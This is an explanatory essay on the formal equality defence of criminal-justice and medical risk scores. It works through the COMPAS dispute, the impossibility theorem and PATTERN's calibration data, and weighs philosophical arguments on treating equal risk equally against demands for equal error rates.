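# The formal equality defence of risk scores: equal treatment of equal risk, and the unequal error rates that follow

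## Risk scores, base rates and why their errors fall unequally

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest within two years, a default on a loan or an admission to hospital. Most scores come from statistical models. A developer takes the records of people whose outcomes are known, finds which facts about them (age, past convictions, missed payments, test results) were associated with the outcome, and turns those facts into weights or points. An official then enters the same facts for a new person to get an estimate. Courts use these scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, lenders to decide whether to grant a loan, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to select cases to investigate. The score is usually one input among several, and a person makes the final decision.

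The US federal prison system is a current example. The First Step Act of 2018 requires federal prisons to assess every sentenced prisoner's risk of recidivism (a return to crime), and the Bureau of Prisons (2026) restated this requirement in a May 2026 policy. Prisons use the assessments to steer prisoners into programmes that can earn them credits toward early release, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

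A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome a risk score predicts, and base rates often differ between groups. When two groups have different base rates, a score that is equally accurate for both will usually produce more false alarms about the group with the higher base rate, which critics regard as discrimination. According to the formal equality defence, treating equal risk equally is the right standard of fairness for risk scores, and unequal error rates are an acceptable byproduct. The defence is named after formal equality, the principle that decision-makers should treat people alike when they are alike in the relevant respect, whatever their group. Under the defence, the relevant respect is estimated risk.

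Much of the argument is moral and legal, but it rests on a small amount of arithmetic that both sides accept.

### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate began with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the American company Northpointe, now called Equivant. Soon after an arrest, staff fill in a questionnaire of more than 130 items, partly by interviewing the defendant and partly from official records, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

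In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, tested the tool on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom officials had assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records running to April 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal offences. The reporters counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk", because Northpointe had written in its guide for practitioners that both draw more interest from supervising agencies than low scores do.

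For the 7,214 people with enough follow-up, of all races, the reporters then counted who had which label and who had a new arrest. The counts for black and white defendants were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

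Of the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 had been labelled higher-risk, a false positive rate of 44.8%. The rate for white defendants was 23.5%. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who did have a new arrest, 47.7% had been labelled low-risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants with a new arrest. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

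In reply, Northpointe divided the same people differently, taking everyone labelled higher-risk and checking how often the label had turned out right. It was right for about 60% of them in each group. By the newsroom's own counts, 63% of the black defendants with the label and 59% of the white defendants with it were arrested again. A judge who read "higher risk" on a file could therefore take it to mean much the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and on that ground Northpointe called the scores unbiased.

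Both calculations are correct, but they divide figures from the same table by different totals. ProPublica's other evidence did not settle the matter either. In its regression, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. But the regression also controlled for whether the person went on to have a new arrest, so it refines the false-positive comparison and is not separate evidence that the scores overstated anyone's risk. If anything, the scores slightly understated black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', since ProPublica found that black defendants had new arrests at a higher rate in every risk category. The comparison between men and women drew much less attention but gave clearer evidence of overstated risk. Over two years, 61.2% of the men with a high score had a new arrest, compared with only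 47.5% of the women with a high score.

The data have a fault that affects Northpointe's side of the argument more than its critics'. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that officials had scored 998 people in the two-year sample after 1 April 2014, less than two years before the records end. All of them were recidivists. The reporters had rightly dropped people without a new arrest whom they could not follow for two years, but had kept people in the same position who did have one. Removing the 998 lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate does not change, since it depends only on people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changes, so the disparity that started the dispute remains. The share of higher-risk labels that turn out right does fall. If both error rates stay the same, a base rate of 36.2% implies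 that about 52% of all defendants with that label had a new arrest, rather than the 61% in the published counts. The base rates usually quoted from this sample, 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, must be too high for the same reason.

### One example for all the measures

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Everyone has a risk score of either 20% or 60%, and a score of 60% counts as "high risk". Group A has 600 people at 60% and group B has 300.

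| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 60%, high-risk label | 600 | 300 |
| – have the outcome | 360 | 180 |
| – do not have it | 240 | 120 |
| Score 20%, low-risk label | 400 | 700 |
| – have the outcome | 80 | 140 |
| – do not have it | 320 | 560 |
| Everyone with the outcome | 440 | 320 |
| Everyone without it | 560 | 680 |

The outcome is the event the developer built the score to predict, which statisticians call the target variable. In criminal justice it is usually a recorded arrest, which is an imperfect stand-in for crime.

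The score has calibration within groups, which means that in each group, about 60% of people given a score of 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. At 60%, 360 of 600 people in A and 180 of 300 in B have the outcome. At the lower score, 20%, 80 of 400 in A and 140 of 700 in B have it. Many real tools give points or ranks instead of percentages, and the usual test for those is whether people with the same number of points have the outcome equally often in each group. The cut-off for the label is also the same for everyone. Under this single-threshold rule, the same level of estimated risk leads to the same label or decision whoever the person is.

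The remaining measures concern the label, and each is one count divided by another.

| Measure | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the outcome ÷ the whole group | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | high-risk people with the outcome ÷ all high-risk people | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | low-risk people without the outcome ÷ all low-risk people | 80.0% | 80.0% |
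| False positive rate (FPR) | high-risk people without the outcome ÷ everyone without the outcome | 42.9% | 17.6% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | low-risk people with the outcome ÷ everyone with the outcome | 18.2% | 43.8% |

A label has predictive parity when its positive predictive value is the same in each group, so that people labelled high risk have the outcome equally often. Northpointe appealed to predictive parity in its reply. A label has error-rate balance, which computer scientists also call equalized odds, when its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same across groups. The newsroom complained that COMPAS lacked error-rate balance. The label in the example has predictive parity but falls far short of error-rate balance, which is roughly how COMPAS looked in Broward County.

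The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are labelled high risk, so its denominator in group A is 560. It is easily confused with the share of high-risk labels that are mistaken. That share is 40% in both groups, and its denominator in group A is the 600 people labelled high risk. Most of the public confusion over COMPAS comes from mixing up these two fractions, because "wrongly labelled high risk" can describe either.

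A group's false positive rate depends on how its members are spread along the scale as well as on how well the score works, so the same score and cut-off can produce very different rates. A person at 60% has the same 40% chance of turning out not to have the outcome in either group. But group A has twice as many people at 60% as group B, and so twice as many people whose label proves mistaken, 240 against 120. Group A also has fewer people without the outcome, which raises its false positive rate further because the mistaken labels are divided by a smaller number.

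### From the base rate to the error rates

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the exact link between the measures in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It follows from the definitions in a few steps. Let N be the number of people in a group and p the group's base rate, so that pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not.

Start with the people who have the outcome and the high-risk label, the true positives. The label misses a share FNR of the people with the outcome and catches the rest:

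true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

In group A that is 0.818 × 440 = 360.

Next come the false positives, the people with the label who do not have the outcome. Among people with the label, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive:

false positives = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN

In A the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or two false positives for every three true ones, which gives 240. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. N cancels, and what remains is the identity:

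FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group, 0.786 in A and 0.471 in B. The middle factor depends only on how often the label is right, and is 0.667 in both groups. The last factor is the share of people with the outcome who receive the label, 0.818 in A and 0.563 in B. The product is 42.9% for A and 17.6% for B, as in the table.

If a label has predictive parity and base rates differ, the middle factor is the same for both groups but the first factor is not, so at least one of the error rates must also differ. Suppose someone raised A's false negative rate to B's 43.8% while keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) at 60%. A's false positive rate would fall, but only to 29.5%, still well above B's 17.6%. The only exception is a label with a PPV of 100%, which makes the middle factor zero, so neither group has any false positives.

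In the Broward counts, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, the gap that started the dispute. The identity splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together: 1.63 from the difference in base rates (51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants), 1.38 from the larger share of black recidivists whom the label caught, and 0.85 from the label being correct slightly more often when applied to black defendants, which narrowed the gap. These factors are not independent causes, since moving the cut-off changes two of them at once. Still, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* is right that, with these base rates, some imbalance had to appear at any cut-off where COMPAS had predictive parity, though its size was not fixed in advance.

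### The impossibility theorem

The identity is about labels. A score also has values above and below the cut-off, and someone might hope that the conflict comes from squeezing a whole scale into two boxes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that it does not. They asked for three properties of the score itself:

- calibration within groups;
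- balance for the negative class: among people who do not have the outcome, the average score is the same in each group;
- balance for the positive class: among people who do have the outcome, the average score is the same in each group.

The two balance conditions extend error-rate balance to graded scores. Both fail in the worked example. People without the outcome have an average score of 37.1% in group A and 27.1% in group B, and people with the outcome have an average score of 52.7% in A and 42.5% in B.

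The theorem is that a score can have all three properties only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Perfect prediction means that the available facts determine with certainty who will have the outcome, so everyone can get a score of 0 or 100%. The theorem applies however the score is produced, whether by software or by a judge who writes down hunches as percentages.

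Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short route to the result that needs nothing beyond averages. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. (In the example, 600 people at 60% and 400 at 20% average 44%.) Suppose the score also has both kinds of balance. Write x for the average score of people with the outcome and y for the average score of people without it; by assumption x and y are the same in both groups. Then:

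base rate of A = (base rate of A) × x + (1 − base rate of A) × y

base rate of B = (base rate of B) × x + (1 − base rate of B) × y

Subtracting one line from the other leaves

difference in base rates = (difference in base rates) × (x − y)

Either the base rates are equal, or x − y equals 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so x − y can equal 1 only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction. In the worked example, x − y is about 0.16 in A and 0.15 in B.

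Neither exception helps much in practice. No one predicts rearrest or illness perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible for a score to have all three properties, but Kleinberg and colleagues show this with a score that gives everyone the same number, and a more informative score can still have unequal error rates when base rates are equal. They also proved that a score can come close to having all three properties only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect.

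The theorem leaves open which property to give up. Its proof contains no premise about fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice. Proponents of the defence therefore need a reason for preferring calibration, as their critics do for preferring balance. Either side can fairly use the theorem to reject the suggestion that a better-designed tool would satisfy everyone.

### Two results from 2026

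"Close to" is vague, and an agency that is choosing between tools will want to know how much imbalance it has to accept. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer with an equation. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, and allow it to be miscalibrated within groups. Then, for an outcome that either happens or does not:

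imbalance between groups + miscalibration within groups = mean-squared error × difference in group share

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. It is the product of the mean-squared error and the difference in group share. Mean-squared error measures inaccuracy. It is the average, over everyone, of the squared gap between a person's score and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). In the worked example it is 0.196. The difference in group share is the proportion of A among people with the outcome (57.9%) minus the proportion of A among people without it (45.2%), or 0.127. The budget is therefore about 0.025.

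On the left-hand side, the weight on each imbalance is larger when the outcome in question is common and when both groups are well represented among the people who have it. The example has no miscalibration, so the two imbalances must account for the whole total. The gap of 10.1 percentage points among people without the outcome contributes about 0.0155, and the gap of 10.2 points among people with it contributes about 0.0095.

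A developer who adjusts a score without changing its accuracy can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Total unfairness falls as accuracy rises. When Elzayn and Goldin tried a range of fairness adjustments on standard datasets, many mostly swapped one kind of unfairness for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to raise the total. The 2016 theorem is a special case. If both terms on the left are zero, either the error or the difference between the groups must also be zero.

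The terms in the equation carry signs, so miscalibration against a group can cancel against imbalance in its favour, and the budget can be near zero even when there are two large unfairnesses in opposite directions. Elzayn and Goldin say that this cancelling has no moral weight. They also show that the conflict between calibration and balance, which holds for yes-or-no outcomes, need not arise when the outcome is a quantity, such as a sum of money. They construct an imperfect prediction of a quantity that is calibrated and balanced even though the two groups have different averages. A welfare agency predicting the amount of an overpayment may therefore be able to achieve both properties when a court predicting rearrest cannot, although the example is stylised and they also identify conditions under which the impossibility returns.

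The other general result, from Smola and Smola, is a proof that meeting a finite list of criteria cannot establish that a model is fair. They treat a criterion as a comparison of averages, such as the average rate of high-risk labels in each group. If the facts recorded about the two groups differ in any way, some comparison will be unequal, however many others are equal. This holds even when base rates are equal. Conflicts between definitions of fairness were known before COMPAS. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions and showed that they could not all hold together. Smola and Smola bring the older results together by showing that, when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three broad standards: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution in each group among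 people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in each group.

How much the theorem adds to the dispute depends on what counts as a fairness criterion. In the theorem, almost any function of a person's recorded facts qualifies, including many that no one would consider a test of fairness. Critics of COMPAS objected that, among people who did not reoffend, black people were more likely to have been labelled higher risk, which is a more specific complaint than that some average differed between the races. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor who offers a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it doesn't help us decide whether error-rate balance belongs on the list.

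### PATTERN, a tool in current use

COMPAS in Broward County came close to the case in which a score means the same thing for each group and only the error rates differ. PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), the tool that US federal prisons use, does not come close. It adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes, then sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. There are separate versions for men and women, and for any recidivism and violent recidivism.

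Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programming, and those who stay in the minimum or low categories on both versions earn 5 days more. A prisoner wrongly placed in a higher category can therefore lose the extra credit.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) scored 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019 and followed them for three years. Recidivism meant a new arrest or a return to federal custody. The percentages below are for men scored on the version of the tool that predicts any recidivism. The four middle columns give the share of each risk category who were recidivists, calculated from the published counts. The error rates count people in the medium and high categories as labelled high-risk.

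| Men | Base rate | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 50% | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 72% | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 28% | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% | 12% | 37% |

Calibration requires the figures in each of the four middle columns to be about equal, and they are not. In every category, black men had a lower recidivism rate than white men, and Native American men in the low category had a slightly higher rate than black men in the medium category. Some rates are unreliable because the groups are small (only 34 Native American men were in the minimum category), and men in the same category can have different numbers of points. But the pattern persists when the National Institute of Justice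 compares men with exactly the same number of points. Relative to white men, the probability of recidivism was 6.6 percentage points lower for black men, 4.3 lower for Hispanic men, 9.3 lower for Asian men and 12.5 higher for Native American men. The gap between black and white men had grown since the previous year's review.

Black men with no later arrest were more than twice as likely as white men with no later arrest to have been labelled high-risk (41% against 19%), and differing base rates are only part of the explanation. Chouldechova's identity splits the ratio of 2.14 into three factors that multiply together: 1.32 from base rates, 1.23 from the label catching a larger share of black recidivists, and 1.32 from the label being right less often for black men. The last factor narrowed the gap with COMPAS but widens it with PATTERN. Defenders of equal treatment for equal risk have as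 much reason as critics to object to this, because black men in the medium category are treated the same as white men whose risk is higher.

In the version for violent recidivism, the points understate black men's risk relative to white men's by 4.9 percentage points. Yet the false positive rate is again much higher for black men, at 47% against 29% for white men. The base rate for violent recidivism was 24.8% for black men and 13.0% for white men. The tool errs in black men's favour on this version and against them on the other, but their false positive rate is higher on both, so nobody could tell from the false positive rates alone which way the tool errs.

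Among women, by contrast, the base rate was lower for black women (26.6%) than for white women (34.2%) on the version for any recidivism. A calibrated score would normally give the group with the lower base rate a lower false positive rate. But black women had a slightly higher one, 13% against 11%, probably because the points overstated their risk by 7.9 percentage points relative to white women's.

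These figures test PATTERN's formula, not its use in practice. Everyone in the sample had left prison before the tool came into service in January 2020, and the researchers calculated the scores later from their files. The National Institute of Justice's main concern about the tool is the miscalibration. It accepts that no tool can meet every definition of fairness at once, and gives priority to whether the same score means the same risk in each group, the standard the formal equality defence also favours.

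The review's consultants have since tried to repair the tool by that standard. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, a conference presentation, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) added a penalty to the fitting process to favour weights that predict well and also keep the rearrest rate at each score similar across races. They had to add further constraints, because the penalty alone could yield a score in which a worse criminal record lowered a prisoner's estimated risk. Calibration improved, and accuracy fell slightly. The chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not fell from 0.78 to 0.77 overall, from 0.80 to 0.79 for white prisoners and from 0.75 to 0.74 for black prisoners. A repair of this kind would remove the part of the false-positive gap that comes from miscalibration, but it could not be expected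 to remove the rest as long as half of the black men and 43% of the white men leaving federal prison are rearrested or return within three years.

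## The argument from treating like cases alike

The formal equality defence begins with a principle that almost everyone accepts and ends with a conclusion that many people reject. It has five premises:

1. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike.
2. When preventing a future harm is what justifies a decision, people are alike if their estimated risk of that harm is the same.
3. So people with the same estimated risk should receive the same score and the same decision, whatever their group.
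4. Where the risks of two groups differ, this practice produces unequal error rates.
5. An agency can remove the gap only by treating people of equal risk differently according to their group.

The conclusion is that the gap is a byproduct of treating people alike, and no unfairness.

Premises 4 and 5 are statistical and close to certain. For premise 4, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for almost every distribution of risk within the groups, decisions that use the best single threshold give the groups unequal false positive rates. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but a slight change in either group's distribution of risk would make the rates unequal.

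The worked example of groups A and B illustrates premise 5. To lower A's false positive rate to B's without changing B's, an agency would have to remove the high-risk label from 353 of the 600 people in A whose estimated risk is 60%. All 300 people in B with the same estimated risk would keep it. The philosopher Robert Long points out in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that adjusting the scores instead of the cut-off makes no difference, because subtracting points from one group's scores is the same as raising that group's threshold. The trivial exceptions are labelling everyone high risk and labelling no one high risk, which make both the error rates and the treatment equal. Better prediction can also shrink the gap in error rates without treating the groups differently.

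Even if all five premises are true, they imply only that removing the gap would be unfair in one way. The gap itself might be unfair in another, so the conclusion needs further support. Long observes that if fairness required both equally accurate scores and equal error rates, we would face a moral dilemma whenever base rates differ, which is almost always. To avoid the dilemma, a defender has to explain why only likeness in estimated risk matters.

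### Aristotle's principle and what it leaves out

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment goes back to Aristotle. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a just distribution as one in which people's shares are proportional to their merit. Quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. But he adds that people who agree on this still disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free birth, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with virtue.

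Modern legal philosophers turned this disagreement into an objection. In *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart wrote that any set of human beings will resemble each other in some respects and differ in others. Until someone establishes which of these matter, "Treat like cases alike" remains "an empty form". Peter Westen went further in a 1982 article, *The Empty Idea of Equality*, calling equality "an empty vessel with no substantive moral content of its own". If Hart and Westen are right, premise 1 adds very little to the argument. A racist official and a scrupulous one could both sincerely accept it, because they would disagree only about which cases are alike.

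Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, an article on risk assessment in American criminal justice, quotes both writers. She notes that legal theorists disagree about whether equality is empty, but widely agree that applying the principle requires a substantive judgement about likeness. In her example of hiring, two applicants with the same skill and experience are alike for that purpose, and an employer who treats them differently invites suspicion. A shared love of mint chocolate chip ice cream does not make two applicants alike in any way that matters to the job. Mayson concludes that a judgement about who is alike is a judgement about the permissible grounds for an action. Someone who calls two borrowers alike because they have equal credit scores accepts that a credit score is a good basis for lending.

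So Hart's objection moves the dispute to premise 2. Defenders of a single threshold have to show that risk is a proper ground for the score, and critics who demand equal error rates have to name and defend a different ground.

### Mayson's answer

For Mayson, the activity itself determines which likeness is relevant. Aristotle reasoned similarly in the *Politics* that the best flutes should go to the best players, not the best-born, because flutes are for playing. A risk assessment is a statement of statistical risk and nothing else. Mayson therefore concludes that "statistical risk is the appropriate basis for statistical risk assessment", and that two people are alike for scoring purposes when they present the same statistical risk.

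On this account, a tool must apply a single threshold to assess risk at all. Suppose two people each have an 8% chance of rearrest for a violent crime, and a tool labels one "high risk" and the other "low risk". Whether 8% is high is a value judgement on which reasonable people may differ, but it cannot be both high and low. A judge therefore learns nothing reliable about risk from the tool's labels.

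Mayson then points out that to demand equal error rates is to treat people as alike when their eventual outcomes match, since each error rate covers only people with the same outcome. She argues that this is incoherent as a basis for prediction, because nobody knows the outcome at the time of the assessment, which is why people assess risk at all. If chance plays any part in people's lives, nobody could know the outcome in advance even in principle. She grants that the approach has some appeal, since it seems fairer to base treatment on what people do than on a mere probability.

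Premise 5 states the practical consequence. To equalise the rates, an agency might have to label white defendants high risk from a 15% probability of rearrest, but black defendants only from 25%. A person with a 20% probability would then be labelled high risk if white but not if black. Mayson calls this "race-specific risk sorting" and denies that it is risk assessment. She makes a similar objection to labelling the same share of each race high risk, because this makes racial groups the units to be treated alike and ignores differences in risk between them.

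She also doubts that "error" is the right word. If a person with a 60% risk does not reoffend, that does not show the estimate was wrong, because four in ten such people are expected not to reoffend. The label would be mistaken only if it meant that this person was certain to reoffend.

The phrase "the same statistical risk" is still ambiguous, because a person's estimated risk depends on which facts go into the estimate. Mayson gives an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested black men constantly for trivial things, so three past arrests said little about a black man's risk but were an unusual and worrying record for a white man. A formula blind to race would give the two men the same score although their risks differed. Mayson writes that Aristotle's principle can be used to defend either colourblindness or a single threshold, but that the two rules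 involve different measures of likeness. Colourblindness treats people as alike if their risk is the same when calculated without reference to race, while a single threshold requires the most precise calculation possible, using race if it improves the estimate. Mayson's argument supports precision, so the strongest form of the defence allows group membership to be considered in estimating risk and requires ignoring it only once the estimate exists.

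### Whether eventual outcomes can count

Mayson is right that an official cannot score a defendant by an outcome that has not happened yet. But the designer of a tool, given past records, can foresee how often a rule will burden people who would not offend. In the worked example, an agency that adopts the label knows that it will apply to a much larger share of such people in group A than in group B. The agency cannot identify these people, but it can choose between a rule with this consequence and one without it.

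This reply is consistent with Mayson's text. She concedes that developers can engineer an algorithm to produce equal false positive or false negative rates, which would be impossible if outcomes were unforeseeable in every sense. Her argument shows that an outcome cannot be an input to an individual's score, but not that expected outcomes are irrelevant to choosing between rules.

People routinely judge rules by their effects on people whom no one can identify beforehand. Legal systems require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials partly to limit how many innocent people are convicted, even though no one can sort the innocent from the guilty when a trial opens. If it made no sense to care about people who can't yet be identified, that reason for the standard would make no sense either. The demand for equal error rates, which concerns how the burdens of a rule fall, is therefore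 coherent, though it may still be mistaken.

Mayson makes a better point in a footnote. Unless prediction is perfect, equal error rates do not ensure that individuals with the same outcome are treated alike. Of the 560 people in group A without the outcome, 240 have the high-risk label and 320 do not. Equalising this error rate with group B's would change those numbers, but some law-abiding people would still get the label while others would not. Error-rate balance is a comparison between groups, so someone who cares about it needs a reason to think fairness should compare groups, and the maxim about like cases doesn't supply one.

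Long offers an explanation of why comparing people by outcome seems natural. Suppose the organiser of a caving trip has to exclude anyone over six feet tall and knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but has room for only 120 of them. The fair method is a lottery in which each eligible person has the same one-in-five chance of losing out, and if men lost more often than women, they could rightly complain. The share of eligible people excluded, which corresponds to the false positive rate, should therefore be the same for each sex, at least in expectation. But this organiser knows who is eligible. If the organiser had to guess people's heights from the length of their strides, equalising the rate would mean excluding some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. Long thinks the demand for equal error rates is appealing because of cases where eligibility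 is certain, and that it loses this appeal in cases of risk. This explains the intuition well, though a critic can accept it and still object to the foreseeable pattern of burdens for other reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the maxim of treating like cases alike can support either side of the COMPAS dispute. Northpointe could say that it treated people with the same score alike, and ProPublica could say that the tool treated people with the same later conduct differently. Mayson's reply settles which likeness an official can use when producing a score, but not which likeness matters when legislators or judges evaluate a whole system. She derives the relevant likeness from the activity being carried out, and evaluating a system is a different activity from assessing risk.

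Even when the aim is to prevent harm, risk is not always the relevant likeness. In an example the entry takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, airports scan every passenger's bag although passengers are not equally likely to be carrying something forbidden. Most people regard this as fair, and many would think it less fair to pick out high-risk passengers for extra screening. The example is a counterexample to the stronger view that people of *unequal* risk must get unequal treatment, but not to premise 3, since passengers of equal risk do get equal treatment. A court that released everyone before trial, or a welfare agency that audited every claim, would also treat equal risks equally. The defence therefore limits how an agency may use risk scores but gives it no reason to use them.

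### From the score to the decision

Premise 3 covers both scores and decisions, but Mayson's argument covers only scores. She defends the single threshold for scores without defending how scores are now used. If a tool predicts any arrest and the real concern is serious crime, she wants officials to stop using that prediction. She also concedes that the criminal justice system should perhaps stop predicting crime altogether, and that historical oppression may make present differences in risk an improper ground for coercion. She says critics should make these objections directly, and that requiring equal error rates is a poor substitute. Where the data are sound, she wants officials to respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible.

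A defender who wants to carry equal treatment through to the decision needs a further argument. One comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (the paper that later grew into the 2023 version), derive a single threshold from the costs and benefits of each possible result. In the simplest case, a correct decision has no cost or benefit and only errors count. Write r for a defendant's risk of offending, c_FP for the cost of a needless detention (a false positive) and c_FN for the cost of a missed offence (a false negative). Detaining the defendant is an error with probability 1 − r, and releasing the defendant is an error with probability r. So:

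expected cost of detaining = (1 − r) × c_FP

expected cost of releasing = r × c_FN

Detention has the lower expected cost when r × c_FN is greater than (1 − r) × c_FP, which rearranges to:

r > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed offence is twice as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detention is a risk of 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If three defendants each have exactly that risk, detaining them all leads on average to two needless detentions, and releasing them all leads on average to one missed offence, which is equally bad. Detention is better above that risk, and release is better below it.

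| A missed offence is … as a needless detention | Detain when risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| one tenth as bad | 91% |
| half as bad | 67% |
| equally bad | 50% |
| twice as bad | 33% |
| ten times as bad | 9% |

The threshold does not depend on a person's group or the group's base rate. If each type of error is equally harmful whoever the defendant is, and the risk estimates are right, the same threshold gives the best decision for each defendant. With a threshold of one third, an official in the worked example would detain everyone at 60% risk and release everyone at 20%, in both groups, which would produce the unequal false positive rates.

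The threshold depends on which costs are counted, so the formula is less precise than it appears. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a pretrial example in which preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, but their threshold is 50%, not one third, because they count the cost of detention for everyone detained, including people who would have offended. A correct detention then gains only 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the loss from a needless one. A defendant with a 40% risk would be detained under the one-third threshold and released under the 50% threshold, although both start from a ratio of two to one. Long adds that needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as reduce their welfare, and that there is no agreed method for weighing risks of the two together. Long therefore treats a threshold as a value judgement, and the expected-cost formula as only one way to arrive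 at it.

The argument works best in medicine. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) use data on about 18,000 American adults to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from a screening test if their risk is above 1.5%. Under a simple formula, that threshold implies that a missed case is about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary test. If doctors apply it to everyone, they fail to screen 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. They could make both figures 0.7% by screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. But a white patient with a 1% risk would then take a test expected to do more harm than good, and an Asian patient with a 2% risk would go without one that would probably be worthwhile.

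Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain why an error rate is a poor guide to whether a rule holds everyone to one standard. That depends on how the rule treats people close to the threshold, for whom the decision could go either way, but an error rate also counts everyone far above and below the threshold.

Pretrial detention differs from diabetes screening in who benefits, which weakens the analogy. A patient bears the inconvenience of the test but also gains from an early diagnosis, so a threshold chosen for the patient's own good needs little further defence. A defendant is detained to protect other people. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the burdens and benefits of detention often stay within one community, because most violent offenders know their victims. If so, and if these burdens and benefits are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society as a whole is also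 best for each community. This reply addresses the complaint that one community bears the burden of another's safety, but not the objection of a defendant who would never have offended and who spends months in jail for the neighbours' benefit.

Mayson bases equal treatment of equal risk on what risk assessment is, whereas the decision-theoretic argument bases it on minimising expected costs, so that argument holds only as long as its assumptions about costs do. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a single threshold may fail if costs differ between people, the decision-maker is averse to risk, resources are too scarce to help everyone who would benefit, or a decision about one person affects what is best for others. The 2023 version describes its approach as consequentialist, meaning that it judges policies by their results.

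### When an error costs one group more

The most serious of these exceptions arises when errors are worse for the members of one group, because the defence's own reasoning can then be a reason against a single threshold. Long argues that a different threshold for that group can then be justified and even required.

Suppose, in the detention example, that a missed offence does 2 units of harm whoever commits it, and that a needless detention does 1 unit of harm to a member of group B but 1.5 to a member of group A, perhaps because people in A are more likely to lose their jobs after a few days in jail. The threshold stays at 33% for B and rises to 1.5/(1.5 + 2), or 43%, for A. Now take a defendant from each group with a 40% risk. For the defendant from B, the expected harm is 0.6 from detention and 0.8 from release, so the official should detain. For the defendant from A, it is 0.9 from detention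 and still 0.8 from release, so the official should release. An official who detained both would be ignoring the extra harm to the defendant from A. In this case equal concern for the two people leads to different decisions at the same level of risk, contrary to premise 3.

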